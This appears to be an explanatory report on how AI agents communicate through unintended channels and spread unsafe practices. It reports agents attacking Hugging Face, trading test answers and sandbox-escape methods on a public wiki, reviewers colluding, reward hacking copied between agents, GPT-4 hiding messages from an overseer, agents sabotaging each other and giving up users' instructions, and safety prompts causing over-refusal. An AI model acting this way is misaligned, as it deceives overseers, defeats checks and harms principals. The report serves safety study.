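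Any agent could post on the board under any name, so names there were as unreliable as display names on Discord. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. But nobody had verified whose key it was when a key first appeared, and one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

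### Agents that declined

METR describes one agent that recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to avoid them. OpenAI quotes similar reasoning, including "clearly unethical. We won't." Neither says how many agents declined for such reasons. Under 10% of established members stayed out of the attack, but this is only a rough upper limit on the share that declined for such reasons, because agents could have stayed out for others.

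When one agent declined, the others were not stopped. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another that there was no user to notify. A reporting tool like the one Anthropic added in its Siren tests would have addressed the second reason, but it might not have changed much, since few agents seem to have thought of reporting anything.

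### What METR could examine

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning. Nearly all of it dated from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the boards that agents had used in training since May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of its safeguards.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty, so many other passages of reasoning are paraphrased. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the omissions the report points out. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its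 drafting and redaction decisions.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models it was investigating, for most of the reading. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the model once overlooked a large amount of data. METR saw no sign that the model lied but could not rule this out.

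METR's figure of about 1,200 agents is fairly solid because a simple text search for the board's location found 1,196 transcripts. The figure of 700 and the agents' motives are less certain because they come from the model's classification of what each agent did.

The transcripts appear to be nearly complete. When METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, it found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. It concludes that the agents in its collection produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. "Well over" is slightly too confident, because one miss in 100 is statistically compatible with a true gap of almost 5%, but a gap of that size would hardly change the account. An earlier version of the investigation used about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

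### OpenAI's explanation

METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the main explanation comes from OpenAI alone. The company trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes the models carried this habit over to settings where the tool was switched off.

According to OpenAI, an agent typically left a note in shared infrastructure as a memory aid for itself or to test the system. Other agents found the note, inferred that other agents were present and began to reply. Training then reinforced the behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. The initial notes resemble those in the coordination experiments described earlier, in which agents seemed to write notes for themselves that others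 then used.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says the tests lacked safeguards that it uses for customers. In a later experiment, its production instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. That experiment measured break-ins, so it does not show how much the same safeguards would reduce messages between agents.

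OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved that monitoring after learning about this incident, and a future case may look different. An alert also would not have helped much if responders had again decided to let the evaluation continue.

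### The public wiki

Agents also used someone else's website, DseWiki, as a message board. Fortune (2026) describes it as a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone could edit. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues in the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, wrote the original report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) links to it in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

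The researchers used the wiki's revision histories to identify about 18,000 posts by agents that described themselves as OpenAI systems. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts appeared under 3,700 names over six weeks, while Fortune gives the period as roughly two months. The number of agents may differ from the number of names, because one agent could use several names or share one with others. The agents traded test answers and ways around their restrictions. Some posts discussed attacking the wiki or posing as its moderators.

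*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a September update in which OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used a public wiki as a shared message board. This acknowledgement is much stronger evidence of OpenAI's involvement than a post signed by an OpenAI agent, which is weak evidence on a site that anyone can edit. As the paper describes it, the acknowledgement confirms the practice but not the figure of 18,000, which remains the researchers' count.

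Volunteers soon found traces of agents on more websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Researchers told Fortune (2026) that they believed these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because these had permission to use the web. Willison describes the task given to the agents on the wiki as a test of web research, whereas Ars Technica reports that it was probably a test of hacking ability.

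A wiki is built to carry messages, but it is still an unintended channel if whoever set up the agents' environment did not mean them to communicate through it. If OpenAI gave the agents web access to look things up, it presumably did not intend them to confer with each other there. As in the Cowork case, access to a site included access to all its functions. OpenAI could rebuild its own package server, but it had no such control over DseWiki, which belonged to a third party.

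### Separate containers that share a network

The OpenAI cases involved internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Wu and colleagues at Tencent looked for similar paths in public software. They examined 14 ways of deploying agents for tests, drawn from 15 code repositories. They read the code and settings for all 14 and ran five small experiments. The table shows the cases they considered most relevant.

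| Deployment | What separate runs have in common | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with Docker | One default network | Information passed between containers |
| Harbor with Docker | No network, since each project has its own | Direct attempt to read across failed |
| Inspect's Docker templates | No network, since it is disabled | Settings close the path |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | A workspace for each task | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
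| WebArena through BrowserGym | Web applications and accounts | Possible path, not tested |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | No data, since each trial starts afresh | Data stayed independent |

The mini-SWE-agent result is the clearest evidence that separate containers can still communicate. By default, mini-SWE-agent puts two containers on the same network. The team placed three newly generated pieces of text in one container and read exact copies from the other, although the containers shared no folder. An attempt to read the text before it was sent failed, as it should have. Turning off the second container's network blocked the transfer, but programs could still run inside that container.

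In this test the researchers supplied the other container's address and used no language model, so it shows that the path was open but not whether an agent would find it. They also chose the 14 cases deliberately, so the results can't be used to estimate what proportion of deployments have such paths. The results do show that neither a benchmark's name nor the word "container" in its description is enough to establish whether runs are isolated. The contrast with Harbor suggests that this particular path is easy to close, because both products use Docker and differ in how they arrange the network.

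SWE-bench Pro has a different fault, which occurs during scoring. If a later attempt overwrites an earlier one's results, the evaluator can attribute one agent's work to another, even if the agents could not communicate while they worked. An operator therefore has to check isolation at each stage of a test, including after the agents have finished.

### Continuing another agent's unsafe work

An open path does harm only if an agent acts on what arrives through it. In the second part of their study, Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 simulated jobs in areas such as software releases, medical data and customer refunds. Each job gave the agent a harmful action that it could take and a safe alternative. The researchers ran every job in three versions:

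- In the normal version, the agent received a legitimate task.
- In the direct version, a user asked for the harmful action.
- In the inherited version, the agent received a record of unsafe work in progress, with the harmful action as the next step, and the single instruction "Continue".

A version of Qwen modified to weaken its refusals had produced the unsafe work. The software counted harm only when the agent being tested carried out the prohibited action, as recorded in a log the agent could not alter. The table gives the percentage of jobs in which this happened.

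| Model | Normal | Direct request | Inherited work | Increase over direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 5 | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 | 35 |

The rate of harm rose from 0–5% on normal tasks to 40–95% with inherited work. Comparing inherited work with direct requests is more informative because the harmful goal is the same in both. GLM-5.3 refused or otherwise avoided most direct requests but carried out more than half of the same actions when they appeared as unfinished work. Testing a model only with direct harmful requests would therefore overestimate how well it resists unsafe work handed over by another agent.

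The evidence for this difference is stronger for DeepSeek than for Qwen. In nine jobs, DeepSeek did harm when it inherited the work but not when asked directly, and no job showed the reverse. If the two versions were equally risky, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. For Qwen the split was two to one, which is no evidence of a difference. Qwen also obeyed nearly every direct request.

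The final step of the inherited work seems to have mattered most. When the researchers cut the record off after about a quarter, half or three-quarters of its length, DeepSeek did no harm. With the whole record, including the pending harmful action, it did harm in 85% of jobs. GLM-5.3-flash did harm in six of the 22 cases where the shortened record ended with a complete action, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in reasoning or ordinary text. But DeepSeek never completed the safe alternative in its shortened runs. It ran out of time or left the job unresolved, so the lack of harm in those runs is not evidence that it recognised the danger.

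The inherited record also differed from a post on a message board. It contained the original harmful request as an earlier message in the conversation, and the unsafe work appeared as something the agent itself had just done. An agent might be more suspicious of a note that a stranger left in a folder name. Wu and colleagues accept that messages agents exchange naturally may differ in authority, format and content, and their experiment did not test such messages.

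### From one agent to many

Wu and colleagues compare the spread of unsafe behaviour to an epidemic. Suppose each of *M* independent decisions has a small probability *p* of starting an unsafe strategy. The probability that at least one does so is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>.

If *p* is one in 10,000, a single decision is very unlikely to go wrong, but across 10,000 decisions the probability is 63%. What happens next depends on

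*R*₀ = *d* × *q*,

where *d* is the average number of other agents that an affected agent passes its work to before someone stops it or it corrects itself, and *q* is the probability that a recipient adopts the strategy. In this simplified model, the strategy dies out if *R*₀ is below 1 and may spread widely if it is above 1. If *q* were 40%, for instance, an affected agent would have to reach more than 2.5 others on average for a large outbreak to be possible.

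The study does not provide real values for these quantities. Each model attempted each normal job once, and finding no harm in 20 jobs is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%, which is far too imprecise to estimate a rare event. The researchers also did not observe a spontaneous cascade. They wrote the unsafe record into the agent's history themselves and did not test whether the recipient would pass it on. The audit and the benchmark were separate experiments, so no agent discovered one of the audited paths and used it to spread unsafe work.

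The OpenAI incident provides some of the missing evidence, since agents found the communication path themselves and many acted on what they read there. But it was not a controlled experiment, and most of the agents ran on the same model and had similar tasks, so some may have had the same idea independently. METR found that two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes on the board separately, about five hours apart, and that a later agent explicitly copied the arrangement after looking at another agent's mailbox.

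The rush to attack Hugging Face looks more like an idea that spread between agents, because hundreds of them changed course within hours of a working method appearing on the board. The wiki case is less clear. Agents could have learned of the site from one another through an unknown path, found it independently, or received the same starting material. Wu and colleagues recommend experiments that record which agent read which message and what it did afterwards, so that researchers can tell whether an idea spread between agents or several agents had it independently.

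## What unintended channels mean for cooperation

An unintended channel can help or harm the principals, depending on what their agents use it for. If Alice's agent leaves Bob's a note that the build server runs out of memory when both compile at once, and the agents start taking turns, both principals benefit. But if the operator has appointed Bob's agent to check the work of Alice's, and the two use the same channel to agree that Bob's agent will pass everything, the check becomes worthless.

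*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Failure to work together is called miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. The paper's definition of collusion doesn't require intent, because simple software can learn to collude without anyone planning it. This is broader than the usual meaning, which implies a secret agreement at someone else's expense. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

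Pricing software that keeps prices high serves the firms that run it and harms their customers. The main concern here is agents that cover for one another, which harms their own principals. Secrecy doesn't reliably show which kind of cooperation is taking place. The agents on OpenAI's package server wrote to each other in plain English while working against the purpose of their evaluation, whereas two agents could use a file that nobody opens for something as harmless as arranging to take turns.

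### Three reviewers and one verdict

Operators often have several agents check the same work so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a fault 10% of the time. All three miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if two of them copy the third's verdict.

Occasional copying is enough to do damage. If the reviewers copy one verdict in a fraction *c* of cases and otherwise work independently, then

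P(all miss) = 0.1*c* + 0.001(1 − *c*).

When *c* is only 10%, the rate is 1.1%, eleven times what it is without copying. An operator who doesn't know about the channel will also take the reviewers' agreement as confirmation.

Closing the channel would restore the 0.1% only if the reviewers were independent to begin with, which is doubtful when they run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time, 18 of which chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models, but still to behave more alike than people would. Three copies of one model may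 therefore miss the same fault even without communicating. Using different models or methods of checking would reduce that risk more than closing a channel would.

Communication doesn't have to destroy independence either. If each reviewer records a verdict before talking to the others, all three can still learn about a fault that only one of them found. But agents are often bad at pooling what they know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The evidence that all four had pointed to the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

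### How cheating spread between agents

The claim that agents copy each other's bad practices is easier to test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

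Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem, while a cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer on the faulty test's input. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of code that their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

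Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and no agent could see another's work. Vaid traced most of this difference to a sentence in the operator's instructions to teams, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not receive it.

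Other agents did affect what happened after that. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated in the main comparisons, all of which used GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Comparison group | Exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Team file shows only honest work, or includes an accepted cheat | 4 | 94 |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an empty file or an accepted cheat | 32 | 70 |
| New problem for a fresh agent with its predecessor's notes, after an empty file or an accepted cheat | 32 | 39 |
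| Network of 256 agents, without or with a cheating neighbour | 2 | 44 |

The effect varied between models. A single accepted cheat in the file raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the team file still showed how to cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats cheated themselves, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled as rejected.

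Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy a teammate's cheat: the "accepted" label works as permission, and the teammate's code supplies a working method. The label experiments support the first, since only the label changed. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Vaid also looked for a sign of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and those that saw it without a label scored 0.35, but the margins of error overlap.

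The network experiment comes closest to showing a cheat spreading by itself. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, cheating did not spread, and none of 3,055 agents cheated. The contrast between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of cause than the team experiments, because Vaid chose which agents sat next to the planted cheater but not which ones later had other cheating neighbours.

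These experiments show that agents can lose their independence through a channel that everyone knows about. They don't show how often agents would find a hidden channel, since the operator supplied the file and most of the first cheats were planted. The tasks were also unusual because no honest solution could pass.

### When a practice keeps spreading

In Wu and colleagues' epidemic model, described earlier, a practice that 40% of recipients adopt can keep growing only if each affected agent reaches more than 2.5 others on average.

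Suppose each affected agent reaches three others and converts 40% of them, or 1.2 on average. The tenth generation then has about six new members for every agent that started the practice. If each agent reaches only two others, it converts 0.8 on average, and the whole chain averages 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. A small change in the number of contacts can therefore determine whether a bad practice dies out or keeps spreading.

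The 40% is not an estimate for any real system. Vaid's 44% can't replace it because it applies to agents with at least one cheating neighbour, some of which had several. Wu and colleagues also warn that repeated contacts and shared causes of failure shift the threshold.

Still, the model suggests that the channels to worry about most are those that reach many agents. A private message reaches one agent, but a post on a board may reach a thousand, and then an adoption rate just above 0.1% would be enough. An operator with limited time should check shared boards and memory stores before checking a network path between two containers.

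Warnings instead lower the adoption rate. In one of Vaid's team experiments, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but only 18 of 84 did so after an honest agent had posted a warning in the team chat. In the simple model, growth would then require about 4.7 contacts, up from about 1.6.

### Agents that can read each other's code

There is also an argument that visibility helps cooperation. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents each have test results the other could use, and each must decide whether to share them. The table shows the value of each outcome to Alice and then to Bob.

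| | Bob's agent shares | Bob's agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's agent shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice's agent withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob's agent shares, Alice gets 5 when her agent withholds and 3 when it shares. If Bob's agent withholds, she gets 1 when her agent withholds and 0 when it shares. Her agent should therefore withhold in either case, and so should Bob's, which leaves each principal with 1 when both could have had 3.

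In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player instead submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and withholds otherwise. If Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If Bob switches to any other program, Alice's withholds and he gets at most 1. The same is true for Alice, so neither has a reason to switch, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Two programs that always withhold are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

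Cooperating only with identical code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with this rule would refuse to cooperate if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that instead look for a proof of what the other will do. One example cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two copies of this program meet, both find the proof if they have enough room to search, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Neither can be exploited, because it is impossible to prove that a program will cooperate when it won't.

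Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and cooperates only if that program does. The unconditional cooperation prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. If *ε* is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, but the program also cooperates 5% of the time with a program that never cooperates.

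This is far from the situation of AI agents on a shared server. The program that Alice's agent reads has to be the one that will run, but a language-model agent's behaviour depends on its model's weights, its prompt, its notes and some chance. Under a shared account, Alice's agent might read the prompt and notes of Bob's agent, but it could prove very little from them, and Bob could change them a minute later. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that this kind of transparency had yet to find practical applications.

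Partial information, such as knowing only that another agent belongs to the same model family, may be enough for some cooperation. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also led to more when successful programs became more common over time. These were formal programs, however. When Anthropic had its agents play the game repeatedly and let them talk, they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

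### Reading in one direction only

The argument for visibility doesn't apply to most of the leaks in this report, because they let one agent read another's files without the other principal's knowledge. Suppose Alice's agent can read Bob's program. Bob's program can't read hers, so it can't make its choice depend on hers, and her agent does best to withhold no matter what it reads. If Bob expects this, he withholds too, and they are back to getting 1 each. If he doesn't know that anyone is reading, he may share and get nothing.

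The harm is easier to see in bargaining. Suppose Bob's agent has noted that he would pay up to $900 for a dataset that Alice would sell for as little as $600. The two agents would probably settle somewhere in between, but if Alice's agent has read the note, it can ask for $899.

Consent matters because it changes what Bob writes. Tennenholtz's players know that the other side will read their programs, so they include conditions such as "share only if you share". Bob's private notes have no such conditions, only his limits and plans. He could publish a short commitment for other agents to check and still keep the rest of his folder private.

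Even mutual, agreed visibility isn't always good for principals. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of collusion between agents that are supposed to check each other. Each agent is tempted to report the other, but both do better by their own standards if neither reports. Their finding that transparency increases cooperation therefore suggests that it could also help such agents collude. An operator might reasonably let two trading agents verify each other's commitments but keep a reviewer from learning about the agent it reviews. Hammond and colleagues add that an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. For example, a ransomware gang gets paid more readily if it can prove that it will restore the victim's files.

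### What closing channels costs

Agents that are isolated from each other may do worse work than agents that can talk. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to measure this loss in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one agent a harmful instruction. The instruction could pass from agent to agent until one of them ordered the laboratory robot to do something dangerous.

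The study compared two kinds of defence. One added a safety instruction to every agent's prompt. The other, called a vaccine, gave every agent a false memory of having dealt safely with a harmful request. Each had a passive version, in which the agent just refuses a harmful instruction, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the instruction from spreading. A separate test checked whether agents would still follow odd but harmless requests. The table gives average percentages across five models.

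| Defence | Simulations without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive instruction | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active instruction | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

This study found mixed effects of security on cooperation, though people often cite it as proof that security reduces cooperation. Safety instructions made agents much less willing to help, but the active vaccine gave the best protection on average without measurably reducing cooperation. None of the defences closed a channel, so the study measured the effect of making agents suspicious and did not test isolating them. It also measured cooperation by whether agents followed odd requests, which is only a rough stand-in for working well together. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

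Later work doesn't suggest a fixed trade-off between security and performance. *architecture matters for multi agent security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of six models with varied agent roles, connections and memory. The same model might refuse a harmful task or carry it out depending on the arrangement, and the safest pattern of connections in one environment was the riskiest in another. Security did not correlate with performance in these tests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists coordinating agents securely at scale without losing efficiency as an open problem.

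Anthropic compared agents with and without a channel more directly. It gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. However, roughly half of the group's flaws were in code that the separate agents were not told to search, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the code that both searched. The forum's clearer benefit was variety. The group specialised, built its own tools, and found all but 12 of its flaws in places or ways that the separate agents had not.

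A channel doesn't guarantee that agents will coordinate. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game, the agents had a forum and a shared code repository, but older models produced hundreds of conflicting changes that nobody merged. Some newer models avoided conflict by rarely editing each other's files.

The lack of an agreed channel did the most visible harm when agents had incompatible instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same machine and told each to convert the same program into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first, and they soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began disabling each other's accounts, stopping each other's programs and disguising malicious code as another agent's work. Each model was tested in 120 four-hour runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force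 or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

In many of the peaceful runs, the agents left each other apologies and proposals in files or in the comments attached to code changes. Closing those channels might have prolonged the fight. But a truce isn't necessarily good for the principals. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest, and the losers gave up the language their own users had asked for. If Bob had been one of those users, his agent would have bargained away his instruction without asking him. Some agents asked a human to step in, which left the decision with someone entitled to make it.

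### Cut, log or train

One response is to cut every unplanned path between agents. This works whatever the model's inclinations, and it suits reviewers particularly well because their verdicts are more informative if they haven't conferred. Hammond and colleagues note that many AI safety proposals, such as having one model oversee another, depend on agents not cooperating.

Some channels can't be closed without stopping the work. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on the public listings that customers needed to see. Closing private channels still has some value, since a list of prices carries far less information than a message board, but an operator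 can't treat the absence of a private channel as proof that agents are acting independently.

Operators can also give agents an official channel and log it. Agents with an easy way to coordinate have less reason to improvise a channel, and the operator can see what they agree on. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations, and using monitoring methods that protect privacy.

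Cheating spread through Vaid's team file even though it was an official, recorded channel, which is a difficulty for supporters of this approach. Logs can also fail to reveal hidden messages. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 concealed messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Reid and colleagues warn that the volume of activity can outgrow people's ability to intervene. If Alice and Bob work for different companies, both also have to trust whoever runs the channel and reads the log.

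Some of these weaknesses look fixable. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. The placement of a warning also matters. When an honest agent put a note above its own code in the team file, it made almost no difference; 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread, though it seems an obvious thing to try.

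The remaining option is to train agents to refuse bad practices and report them. Training can protect an agent even on paths that nobody has discovered, and Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments shows that a model can resist. Honest agents can also protect others by warning them. When one cheater's code appeared without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. Wu and colleagues recommend combining this training with restrictions on unintended paths.

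But Bob can't choose the model that Alice's agent runs on, and a good result in one setting may not hold in another. Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Training can also make agents refuse harmless requests. In the laboratory simulation, one version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of harmless requests without a defence, but 16.7% when instructed to actively resist suspicious ones.

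Reports also have to arrive in time and reach someone who can act on them. In Vaid's experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning after a cheat had been accepted. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) observed agents that told their group about a cheat but had no tools to stop it from spreading. An agent that notices a problem therefore needs a direct way to reach its principal or the operator, and whoever receives the report needs the authority to withdraw the accepted work.
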